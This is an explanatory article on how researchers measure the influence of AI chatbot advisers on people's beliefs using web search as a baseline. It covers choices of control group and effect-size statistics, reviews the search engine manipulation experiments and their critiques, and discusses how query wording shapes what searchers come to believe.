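# Web search as a baseline for measuring the influence of AI advisers

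## What it means to compare an AI adviser with a search engine

An AI adviser is a chatbot that a person consults to form a belief or opinion or to make a decision. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. People ask these advisers about symptoms, purchases, laws and elections, and researchers want to know how much the answers change what people think. The size of the measured change depends on what the adviser is compared with. For example, a voter who spends twenty minutes asking a chatbot about immigration may end up better informed than one who spent the time on a crossword, but no better informed than one who spent it searching Google.

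Many studies compare chatbots with web search because chatbots are partly replacing it. But search also influences people. One example is the search engine manipulation effect, in which opinions shift towards whichever side the order of results favours. Comparing a chatbot with search therefore measures the difference between their effects, rather than the chatbot's effect compared with no help at all.

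### What each tool does with a question

Google describes its search engine as working in three stages. Programs called crawlers follow links and download the pages they find. Software then analyses those pages and stores the information in an index, a very large database. A page may be left out if the site owner blocks indexing or the content is low quality. When someone types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors. These can include the person's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops returns different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Google accepts no payment for a higher rank, though advertisers can buy separate, sponsored places.

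A search engine shows a list of links, each with a title and a short extract. The reader then decides which links to open, which page to believe when two disagree, and whether to search again with different words. Many results pages now also have an answer box, a direct answer above the links that often comes from a language model. Answer boxes complicate the comparison considerably, but "search" in its plain form means the list of links.

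*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body, contrasts the search engine's list of diverse sources with the chatbot's "single, fluent answer". Disagreement between sources shows up as separate links on a results page, but it appears in a chatbot's reply only if the chatbot mentions it. The person can also object or ask for more, and the chatbot's next reply takes the objection into account, which no web page does. Some chatbots run a web search before they reply, so the two tools may draw on the same pages and differ only in what reaches the reader.

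### Why influence is always a difference

Suppose 60% of people agree with a claim after talking to a chatbot about it. This doesn't show that the chatbot influenced them, because they may have agreed beforehand. Asking them before and after helps, but their answers may still change for other reasons. The news may have changed in between, answering a question once may make people think harder about it the second time, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in the meantime.

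Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that a control group shows what would have happened to the patients without the treatment, or with a different one. When people are randomly assigned to talk to the chatbot or not, the groups are alike on average at the start, so a later gap between them that is too large for chance comes from what the experimenters had them do. The adviser's effect is the average outcome in the adviser group minus the average outcome in the comparison group.

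The baseline is the condition of the comparison group. (Some papers also use "baseline" for the answers participants give before the experiment starts.) The size of an effect can be measured only relative to a baseline, and researchers have used at least six different ones.

| What the comparison group does | What the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| No research: answers the same questions without help | Does consulting the adviser change anything? |
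| Placebo: does something unrelated to the question | Does the advice itself matter, beyond the time and attention of taking part? |
| Fixed text: reads an article or guide | Does a conversation do more than reading? |
| Web search: researches the question with a search engine | Does it matter which of the two tools people use? |
| Usual sources: does whatever it would normally do | What would change if people took up the adviser in daily life? |
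| Human adviser: talks to a person | Does the machine move people more or less than a person would? |

A group that does no research mainly shows how much attitudes change on their own. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the experimental literature, notes that many studies measure this change with a group that receives no message. Participants can also serve as their own baseline if they research some topics and not others.

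A placebo is harder to arrange here than in a drug trial, where the dummy pill looks like the real one. Researchers can't disguise a chatbot, so people's expectations of it become part of the effect. The nearest equivalent to a placebo is a conversation about something else. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares persuasive dialogues with control dialogues on other topics, so that both groups at least chat with a machine.

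Ash, Galletta and Opocher used a text baseline with California voters around the November 2024 election. They randomly assigned voters to answer questions about ballot initiatives using either a traditional digital voter guide or a chatbot with access to official voter guide information. Because the underlying material was so similar, any difference between the groups mostly reflects the form in which people received it. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a set of experiments in Hebrew, likewise compared one-off messages with live conversations, and human partners with chatbots.

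Another advantage of a text, as Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, is that everyone reads the same one, whereas participants help create their own conversations. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the exchange down, and the troll escalates it. Random assignment identifies the effect of being sent into the conversation, but without further assumptions it does not identify the effect of what the two sides said there. Much the same holds for search, where people choose their own queries and links. A trial of chat against search therefore compares two activities that participants help to shape.

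Human advisers can serve as a baseline for AI advisers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz alone, with a human persuader in a chat window, or with a language model in the same role, so the experiment had both a no-adviser baseline and a human one. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, points out that a baseline of human experts lets researchers estimate how much language models add to existing means of persuasion.

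The usual-sources baseline comes closest to addressing the question that most worries the public, but it is the hardest to build in a laboratory, and search is at best a stand-in for it. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). In the four weeks before the survey, 54% had used television to follow politics, 36% social media, 29% internet search and 9% chatbots. For most of these people, the realistic alternative to asking a chatbot about politics was something other than an internet search, quite possibly the evening news or nothing.

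### The subtraction behind every comparison with search

The baselines are connected by simple arithmetic. Write A for the average outcome among people who use the adviser, S for the average among people who search, and N for the average among people who do no research. Then

(A − S) = (A − N) − (S − N).

The adviser's effect relative to search equals its effect relative to no research minus the effect of search relative to no research. This holds for any values because N cancels out.

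In an invented trial, 900 people in three equal groups take a test of belief accuracy scored from 0 to 100. The group that did no research averages 52, while the search group and the adviser group both average 60. The adviser therefore raised accuracy by 8 points relative to no research and by 0 points relative to search. A headline saying that chatbots have no effect on what people believe would be wrong, because the adviser raised accuracy as much as search did.

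A zero against search does not even reveal whether anyone learned anything, as two further invented outcomes show.

| Invented outcome | No research | Search | Adviser | Adviser relative to no research | Adviser relative to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools inform | 52 | 60 | 60 | +8 | 0 |
| Neither tool informs | 52 | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Search misleads | 52 | 46 | 52 | 0 | +6 |

Drug regulators know the problem in the middle row. The FDA guidance warns that two treatments also look alike if neither worked in the trial. It uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one, and notes that a finding of "no difference" does not by itself show that the trial had it. The bottom row shows the opposite problem, in which an adviser that taught nobody anything looks helpful because the search results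 were bad.

Adding a third group solves this problem. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help in two survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. Chatbot users learned more than people without help, but their gains did not differ substantively from those of Google users, which is the pattern in the top row of the table.

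Where no single trial has all three groups, a researcher can still subtract across trials. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, illustrates the method with fluoride treatments. On a standardised scale of tooth decay, toothpaste scored 0.34 below placebo in one set of trials and gel scored 0.19 below placebo in another, which puts toothpaste about 0.15 below gel without a head-to-head test. The subtraction is valid only if the two sets of trials are alike in everything else that affects the result, which reviewers call transitivity. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of trials of dietary advice that share a dietitian as the common comparison. If patients saw the dietitian weekly in some trials and monthly in others, the subtraction may fail. Search is a similarly unstable comparison because its results vary with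 the query, the place and the year, so "relative to search" may not mean the same thing in two studies.

### Three things an adviser can change

Belief accuracy is how far people agree with true statements and disagree with false ones. A typical test mixes the two and asks people to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers need both kinds because, if every statement were true, a person who had only become more willing to agree with everything would look better informed.

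Confidence is how sure people are of their answers, right or wrong. A rise in confidence is neither good nor bad in itself, but it becomes a problem when confidence exceeds accuracy. Overconfidence, the gap between how well people think they know something and how well they actually know it, is therefore often a more useful measure. Confidence and accuracy can change separately. Ash and colleagues found that their chatbot both improved answers to in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence.

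Opinion change is movement on a question that has no agreed right answer, such as whether to admit more immigrants or which candidate to vote for. If half the users move one point to the left and half move one point to the right, the average change is zero although everybody moved. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions from the same data, depending on whether they look for a shift in one direction or for any movement.

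### Reading the numbers

Percentage points are easily confused with per cent changes. A change in percentage points is the difference between two percentages, while a per cent change is that difference relative to the starting value. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* uses the example of inflation falling from 3% to 2%, a fall of one percentage point or 33.3 per cent. In a propaganda experiment that *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes, about 24% of people who read no article agreed with a claim, against 47% of those who read one written by a human. The second figure is 23 percentage points higher, or roughly 96 per cent higher. The distinction matters particularly in research on search rankings, where the usual measure, manipulation power, is the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the favoured side.

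Cohen's *d* expresses results from different scales in a common unit. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If scores in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 20 points, the adviser's 8-point gain over no research is a *d* of 0.4. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention with a *d* of only 0.1 could matter greatly if it reliably reduced suicides.

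Every estimate is also uncertain. A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. It helps researchers judge whether an effect is absent. Ordinary significance tests cannot settle this, because a non-significant result may mean that any effect is too small to matter, or only that the study was too small to detect it.

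To tell these apart, researchers can fix a region of practical equivalence, a range of effects small enough to count as zero, before they see the data. Under the rule that Harms and Lakens (2018) describe in *Making 'null effects' informative*, the effect is zero for practical purposes if the whole credible interval lies inside the region, and there is an effect if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the researcher should remain undecided. Their example is a fictional trial of meditation for back pain, in which patients mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from −4.24 to 0.32 millimetres, well inside a region of ±9 millimetres, which is based on the smallest change that patients notice.

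The hypothetical trial of 900 people would fail this test if its region were ±2 points. With 300 people in each group, the interval for the difference between adviser and search would run from about −3 to +3, so a real difference of 2.5 points in either direction would remain plausible. With 3,000 in each group, the interval would shrink to about −1 to +1, and the trial's result of zero would then be evidence that any difference is probably smaller than 2 points.

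## How the order of search results changes opinions

Web search can change people's opinions even when the indexed pages stay the same, because the order of the results affects which pages people open. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which the first result received 32.5% of the clicks, the second 17.6%, and all results beyond the first page 8.5% in total. They investigated whether someone who controlled the ranking could use people's tendency to click the top results to win votes. They named the resulting shift of opinion the search engine manipulation effect, or SEME.

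### Five experiments with a mock search engine

*America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reprints the 2015 paper in full. The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. The researchers wanted voters with no prior loyalties, so they used the 2010 contest for prime minister of Australia between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. On average, participants rated their familiarity with the two candidates at 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

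Participants read short biographies, rated both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which showed 30 real search results, six to a screen, each linked to a real web page. Afterwards they answered the same questions again.

Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. All had access to the same 30 pages, and only the order of the search results differed. Independent raters had scored how strongly each page favoured either candidate. One group saw the results ranked from most pro-Gillard to most pro-Abbott, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

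The fourth experiment repeated the procedure online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth was a harder test because it took place during a real campaign, for India's 2014 parliamentary election, and the voters knew the candidates well. The researchers recruited 2,150 undecided voters and showed them rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. The five experiments had 4,556 participants in total.

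In every experiment, more people chose the promoted candidate after the search than before it. The researchers measured the change with manipulation power, which is (*x′* − *x*)/*x*, where *x* and *x′* are the numbers of people in the biased groups who chose the promoted candidate before and after searching. In the first San Diego experiment, the number rose from 31 to 46, so manipulation power was 15/31, or 48.4%.

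| Experiment | People in biased groups | Chose promoted candidate before | After | Manipulation power | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, bias in plain view | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, light mask | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

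To mask the bias in the second experiment, the researchers swapped the fourth result with the 27th, so that the first screen contained one page favouring the other candidate. In the third experiment they swapped the third result with the 28th, which put the opposing page where more people would see it. The share of participants who showed no awareness of the bias rose from 75% without a mask to 85% with the fourth-place mask and 100% with the third-place mask. It was 91.4% in the US online experiment, which used the third-place mask, and 99.5% in India.

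These figures probably overstate how well the bias was hidden. To avoid suggesting the bias to participants, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, then looked for words such as "biased" in the written replies. Anyone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it, or didn't write a comment, counted as unaware.

Noticing the bias did not clearly protect people from it either. In the US online experiment, manipulation power was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and 36.3% among the 1,280 who did not. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust rankings so much that they take a visible bias as evidence of the candidate's merit. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the experiment did not control who noticed the bias. More attentive readers may have been more likely both to notice it and to absorb what they read.

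### What manipulation power measures

The effect looks about twice as large when expressed as manipulation power as it does in percentage points. Manipulation power divides the gain by the share of participants who chose the promoted candidate before searching, which is roughly half when there are two candidates and the public is undecided. A gain of 18.6 percentage points on a starting share of 50.1% is therefore a rise of 37.1%.

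In *Watching the watchers*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticised manipulation power in detail. Zweig points out that the measure pools the gains of rival candidates, although a real manipulator would promote only one of them. She also shows that manipulation power cannot be a share of voters, because it can exceed 100%. For example, if each candidate starts with 200 votes in each of three groups of 600 people, and the promoted candidate in each group finishes with 420, the promoted candidates gain 660 votes in total. They started with 600 in total, so the manipulation power is 110%.

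Zweig further objects that Epstein and Robertson left the control groups out of the calculation. In the US online experiment, Gillard's share rose by 24.6 points with the ranking that favoured her, while Abbott's rose by only 12.6 with the ranking that favoured him. But Gillard also gained 6.3 points in the control group, presumably because the pages made her look like the better candidate. Compared with that group, the rankings added 18.3 points to Gillard's share and 18.9 to Abbott's. The pooled figure of 18.6 points is therefore a fair estimate here, because the drift towards Gillard added to her gain and subtracted from his.

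Her objection to the most quoted numbers is harder to answer. According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", but the figure in the Indian experiment, by far the most realistic, was 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson raised this to 19.8% by removing 56 people who had chosen the promoted candidate before the search and abandoned that candidate afterwards. They reasoned that a search company could identify such contrary voters and avoid showing them the biased ranking.

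Removing the participants who moved away from the promoted candidate necessarily inflates the result. Of the 2,150 participants, 133 moved to the promoted candidate and 56 moved away, for a net gain of 77 on a base of 728. Without the 56, the gain is 133 on a base of 672, or 19.8%. If 56 people had moved in each direction, the ranking would have had no net effect, but the same procedure would still have given a manipulation power of 8.3%. Zweig reads the Indian data as showing that the rankings moved between 2% and 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate.

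An even larger figure of 80%, with a confidence interval from 62.5% to 97.5%, comes from one subgroup in the US online experiment, moderate Republicans. The researchers picked out this subgroup after looking through many overlapping ones, which Zweig compares to rolling a die until an impressive run of sixes turns up. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, still describes the 2015 experiments as showing that biased results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

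### A replication, and three ways to weaken the effect

The effect remains despite all of this. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the US online experiment using the 2015 UK election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. They recruited 3,600 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants came from 39 countries, but 85.9% were in the United States and 10.8% in India.

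One third of the participants saw the rankings without a warning. Manipulation power in this group was 39.0% (95% confidence interval 34.2% to 43.9%), close to the 37.1% in the earlier experiment. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) later found 44.1% among 208 people who saw only a ranked list.

The other participants saw one of two warnings. A banner above the results, stating which candidate the ranking favoured, cut manipulation power to 22.1%. Adding a mark beside each result to show which candidate it favoured cut manipulation power further, to 13.8%. Participants who saw the marks could tell that results from the 16th onward favoured the other candidate, and they spent noticeably more time on those pages. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from broader reading rather than greater suspicion of the top results.

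Warnings also changed the effect of noticing the bias. Without a warning, manipulation power was 67.9% among people who noticed the bias and 36.8% among the rest. With the simple banner the pattern reversed, to 16.7% among those who noticed and 23.6% among the rest. Perhaps people who discover a slant for themselves take it as a recommendation, and a warning leads them to discount it instead.

Only an alternating order, with one page favouring Cameron and then one favouring Miliband, eliminated the effect. Epstein and colleagues compare it to an equal-time rule for broadcasters. This conclusion is a little circular, because the alternating order was the experiment's control condition and favoured neither candidate, so there was no favoured candidate for votes to shift towards. It still suggests what a search company could aim for on two-sided questions, though most questions don't have exactly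 two sides.

### Topics other than elections

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the same method to three questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They collected the data in March 2016 from 1,137 Mechanical Turk workers, after turning away anyone who reported strong beliefs about the topic. Participants read a paragraph of about 100 words for each side and gave their opinions, then did so again after searching for up to 15 minutes.

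A group of 246 people saw a biased ranking of search results about artificial intelligence. Before the search, 124 of them (50.4%) chose the side their ranking would promote, about what chance would produce. Afterwards, 155 (63.0%) did. The manipulation power was 25.0%, because the net increase of 31 people is 25.0% of the original 124. As a share of the whole group, the increase was 12.6%, or about one person in eight.

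The participants also placed themselves on an 11-point scale between the two views. Scores are coded so that higher numbers mean more support for the promoted side. The average rose from 0.004 before the search to 0.96 after it, and the standard deviation went from 3.0 to 3.1. Dividing the shift of 0.956 by the average standard deviation of 3.05 gives a Cohen's *d* of about 0.31, between the conventional thresholds for a small and a medium effect. The same calculation gives similar values for the other topics.

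| Topic | Chose promoted side before | After | Manipulation power | Change in percentage points | Cohen's *d* | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 124 of 246 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 | 0.31 | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 136 of 286 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 | 0.40 | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 135 of 252 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 | 0.27 | 28.6% |

The size of the effect again depends on the comparison. After the search, the group with the pro-AI ranking averaged 1.99 in favour of artificial intelligence and the group with the anti-AI ranking averaged 0.18. That gap corresponds to a *d* of about 0.63, twice the earlier figure, because it sets two opposite pushes against each other. (The control groups drifted as well, although their results alternated between the sides.)

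The experiments randomly assigned which view each person's results promoted, so the ranking must have caused the gap between the groups. They are weaker evidence of who would be affected outside the laboratory, because they deliberately excluded people with firm opinions. They also did not test whether the new opinions lasted until the next day. Epstein and Li acknowledge both limits.

### Position and exposure

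These experiments show that ranking changes opinions, but not how it does so. One possibility is an order effect, in which people who read the same results give more weight to those ranked higher. Another is an exposure effect, in which people move towards the majority view among the results they read, and ranking matters only because it determines which results those are.

Epstein's experiments cannot separate these explanations. Everyone could reach the same 30 pages, but few people read more than a handful of them. At least five of the six results on the first screen favoured the same candidate, so a person who read only that screen saw a one-sided set of pages as well as a one-sided order.

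*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) reports a study designed to isolate the order effect. The researchers put ten results on a single page, five supporting a claim and five opposing it, and varied only their order. The low-bias version mixed the two sides, the extreme version put all five results for one side first, and a moderate version fell in between. The study crossed these three versions with five topics, such as whether zoos should exist and whether obesity is a disease. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The final sample was 364 people with mild opinions, each of whom had to spend at least two minutes with the results.

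Participants' opinions changed, but apparently not because of the ranking. Seventy per cent changed their answer by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change did not differ significantly between the three levels of bias (*p* = 0.19). The data were 8.56 times as probable if ranking had no effect as if it had one. By convention, a Bayes factor of this size is moderate evidence for no effect.

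The study's weak point is its outcome measure. The researchers preregistered the signed change in attitude but tested the absolute change, which ignores direction, because half of the rankings favoured each side and signed changes could have cancelled out. However, absolute change can miss the effect of a biased ranking. Suppose half the people shown a mixed ranking move up one point and half move down one point, while everybody shown a biased ranking moves one point towards the side it promotes. The average absolute change is one point in both groups, although the ranking determined the direction of every change in the second. The researchers could have avoided both problems by counting each change as towards or away from the promoted side.

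Draws and colleagues examined the direction of opinion change in an unplanned, exploratory analysis. When the ranking was extremely biased, people whose results began with supporting pages moved 0.50 points towards support, and people whose results began with opposing pages moved 0.17 points towards opposition (*p* = 0.01). The difference of 0.67 points is a *d* of roughly 0.48. This is fairly close to Epstein and Li's figure of 0.63 for opposite rankings on artificial intelligence, although the comparison is rough because the two calculations use different standard deviations. An unplanned test with a *p*-value of 0.01 is weak evidence on its own, and it would have missed the stricter threshold of 0.006 set for the planned tests. Still, the study is a poor basis for concluding that ranking has no effect.

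The study gives better evidence about how ranking changes opinions, apparently by changing which pages people read. In the extreme condition, supporting pages made up 74% of the pages people opened when they were ranked first and 32% when they were ranked last. Across the whole sample, people who opened a larger share of supporting pages moved further towards support, with a correlation of 0.34. People showed no sign of preferring pages that matched their initial opinion, so the correlation is less likely to reflect prior leanings alone. Among the 77 people who read equally many pages on each side, the ranking made no detectable difference, as we would expect if it works by changing what people read. However, only a large difference would have been detectable in such a small group, and these people had in effect selected themselves by reading evenly.

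The most plausible explanation for both sets of experiments is that people open the results that rank high, then move towards the view that most of those pages support. If so, a balanced first page should remove much of the effect even when one side holds the top position, provided people read past the first few results. The 2017 warnings also fit this explanation, since they led people further down the list.

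Epstein's group attributes the effect to learned trust. According to Epstein and Li, about 86% of searches are for simple facts, and the correct answer almost always appears at the top. People learn from these searches to rely on the first result, and they carry the habit over to questions with no single answer. This could explain both why people open high-ranked pages and why they might give those pages extra weight, so it does not settle the dispute.

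Epstein and Li nevertheless cite Draws and colleagues among the works that "partially or fully replicated" the effect. That is hard to defend, because Draws and colleagues found no effect of ranking in their planned test and concluded that the effect does not occur in every biased ranking. Eight of the fifteen works on the list come from Epstein's own group, and two of those are on other subjects, targeted messages on Twitter and people's willingness to disclose personal information. Independent researchers have, however, found the effect for vaccination and medical treatments, as Draws and colleagues acknowledge.

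### From a mock search engine to an election

Epstein and Robertson turned their results into a claim about elections with a short formula. The largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn in a two-person race is

W = i × u × VMP,

where i is the share of voters with internet access, u is the share of those voters who are undecided, and VMP is manipulation power, which the paper calls vote manipulation power. They describe VMP here as the proportion of undecided voters whom the ranking can sway. Zweig is right that this is a mistake, but the formula itself works if the undecided voters start out evenly split. Take 1,000 voters, of whom 800 are online and 80 of those are undecided, 40 leaning each way. A manipulation power of 25% raises the favoured candidate's total from 40 to 50 and lowers the rival's from 40 to 30. The new margin is 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate, although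 the ranking moved only ten people.

Replacing the 25% with the 10.6% from India lowers the margin to about 0.85%, which comes from moving roughly 0.4% of all voters. As a share of the electorate, this is about the same size as the estimate Epstein and Robertson cite for the influence of Fox News on the 2000 US election, between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes, although they describe that influence as small compared with SEME. An influence of this size could still matter, since the Australian election in their experiments had a winning margin of 0.24%.

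Even the 0.85% figure depends on the assumption that every undecided voter with internet access searches for the candidates, sees a biased ranking, keeps the new preference until polling day and then votes. The experiments provide only weak evidence about most of these steps.

Much of the large effect in the early experiments came from people's ignorance of the candidates. In the US online experiment, manipulation power was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. Zweig remarks that it is hardly surprising that almost any information sways people voting in a contest they do not care about. The effect was smallest in India, where voters knew the candidates, but the country, number of candidates and choice of web pages also differed.

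The experiments also measured opinions minutes after a single search. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might be transient and that laboratory shifts sometimes last only hours. They reply that a real manipulator could show people biased rankings hundreds of times. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a later paper from the group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. This partly answers the objection, but during a campaign people also encounter opposing messages between searches.

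The mock engine was also unusually one-sided. It ranked its 30 pages from the strongest for one candidate to the strongest for the other, which is about as biased as their order could be. When Draws and colleagues used a moderately biased order, people who saw opposite rankings differed by only 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, a quarter of the difference under extreme bias. Epstein and Li counter that their simulator left out search suggestions and answer boxes, which could strengthen the effect if they favored the same candidate.

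Participants also had nothing else to consult, whereas voters have television, newspapers, friends and their own memories of the candidates. Epstein argues that search is different because it has no competition. A campaign can respond to an attack advertisement with one of its own, but it can't respond to a ranking when one company handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China. This is a good argument that opponents could not easily correct a biased ranking, but a less convincing one that the ranking would go unopposed, since opponents could still reach the same voters through every other medium.

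Finally, real users do much to determine which pages they end up reading. *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms* (Slechten, Courtois and colleagues, 2021) treats a search as a sequence from the first query to the final choice of a page, in which the user and the platform both narrow the options at each stage. The SEME experiments remove the early part of this sequence. In the 2017 replication, for example, participants could not change the query. Rieger, Kulane and colleagues found that attitude change after searching depended on people's confirmation bias and the initial strength of their attitudes, but not on which search system they used.

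Robertson, the co-author of the original experiments, later led a study of real Google use. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) compared the links people were shown with the links they chose. According to Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, participants' political identification had little effect on how much partisan news appeared in their results, but it was clearly related to the polarising content they engaged with. An experiment that gives everyone the same query and pages cannot measure how much these choices would weaken or strengthen the effect of a biased ranking.

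### The case against Google

Epstein has claimed that real search rankings favour one side, that a company arranges this on purpose, and that this has changed the result of an election. Each claim needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that a ranking can shift opinions. In the 2023 testimony, Epstein stated that Google alone shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and warned that, without monitoring, the company could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024. In an article for ProMarket, Epstein wrote that Google has probably been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections.

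That last figure closely matches a statistic in the 2015 paper, that nearly 25% of national elections end with a margin under 3%. This statistic counts close elections, so it indicates how many a biased ranking might be able to tip under the formula's assumptions, but not whether the rankings in those countries were biased or in whose favour.

Epstein's evidence of actual bias comes from software that records what appears on volunteers' screens. In 2022 the project preserved more than 2.5 million search results, suggestions and similar items from the computers of 2,742 voters in ten swing states, and Epstein reports extreme political bias in the content voters receive. The testimony cites conference papers for these findings, whereas the laboratory experiments appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Recording real screens is a sensible way to study rankings that vary from person to person, but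 the recordings are hard to interpret because results that lean left could reflect the pages publishers produce and other sites link to, as well as a decision inside the company.

Epstein's most direct argument that the bias was intentional is his claim that Google switched off the political bias in its search results on the same day that three US senators wrote to its chief executive about the monitoring data. If independent recordings confirmed such an abrupt change, it would be hard to explain as a coincidence, but in his testimony he again cites only a conference presentation.

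A Google spokesperson said in 2018 that the company never ranks search results "to manipulate political sentiment", according to ITPro's *Google denies Trump's claim that it's meddling with search results*. When President Trump repeated a version of the 2.6 million figure the following year, Google replied that the underlying report had been "debunked since it was made", according to GigaLaw's *Google Denies Trump's Accusations of 'Manipulation' During 2016 Election*. Google's denials prove little, but the burden of proof is on its accusers. Fortune (2018) judged that there was no firm evidence that Google manipulated results to promote a liberal viewpoint, and Epstein's later testimony does not connect the recorded results to company decisions or to votes.

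A weaker version of the argument is that rankings can sway opinion without anyone intending it. Epstein and Robertson had already noted in 2015 that an algorithm might favour a candidate unintentionally, for instance because popular sites rank higher and high rank makes them more popular. Epstein and Li go further and argue that every useful ranking is biased in some sense, since its purpose is to put some pages above others. On a disputed question, the top pages will often lean one way, and people without a settled opinion will tend to follow. The experiments support this claim much better than they support the accusations against Google, although only audits of real rankings can show how far results lean on any given question.

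## How queries and weak sources change what searchers believe

Search can mislead people even when nobody has tampered with the ranking. Someone who already thinks coffee is harmful may type words that bring up pages about harm, and someone checking a false news story may find that only unreliable sites have covered it. Either problem makes search an awkward baseline, because compared with doing no research, searching can help on one question and hurt on another.

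### How beliefs get into the query

People's search queries tend to reflect their beliefs, so the results tend to leave those beliefs in place. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, call this the narrow search effect and tested it in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. The effect can occur even when people don't want to be proved right. Urminsky explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* that people's preconceptions shape how they word a question, even if they don't intend it.

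According to Google's records, in the weeks after the November 2020 US presidential election, the higher a state's Republican vote share, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than "Biden win" or "Biden won". The correlation across states was 0.53.

Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people for their beliefs on topics such as the health effects of caffeine and the future of crime rates, then had them write a search query to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. Beliefs weakly predicted the lean on all six topics, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24, so prior belief accounted for roughly 2% to 6% of the variation in lean. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when another 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

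Only a minority of queries leaned, from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. Among 73 common real-world Google queries about caffeine, 26% did. But Tulane University's *The silent force behind online echo chambers?* reported that 90% of people phrase queries to match their beliefs, which is far above any share in the ratings. The figure may be a misstatement of a different result, since roughly nine in ten participants said they had not been trying to confirm what they already believed.

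### What opposite queries do to beliefs

To measure the effect of a query that leans one way, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Each person ran the query on Google and then gave an opinion. In a separate study, 774 people read ChatGPT 3.5's replies to the same queries on four of the six topics.

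| Topic | Share of people's own queries that leaned | Correlation of belief with own query | Gap between opposite queries on Google (*d*) | Gap with ChatGPT 3.5 (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | printed as 0.1 |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
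| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

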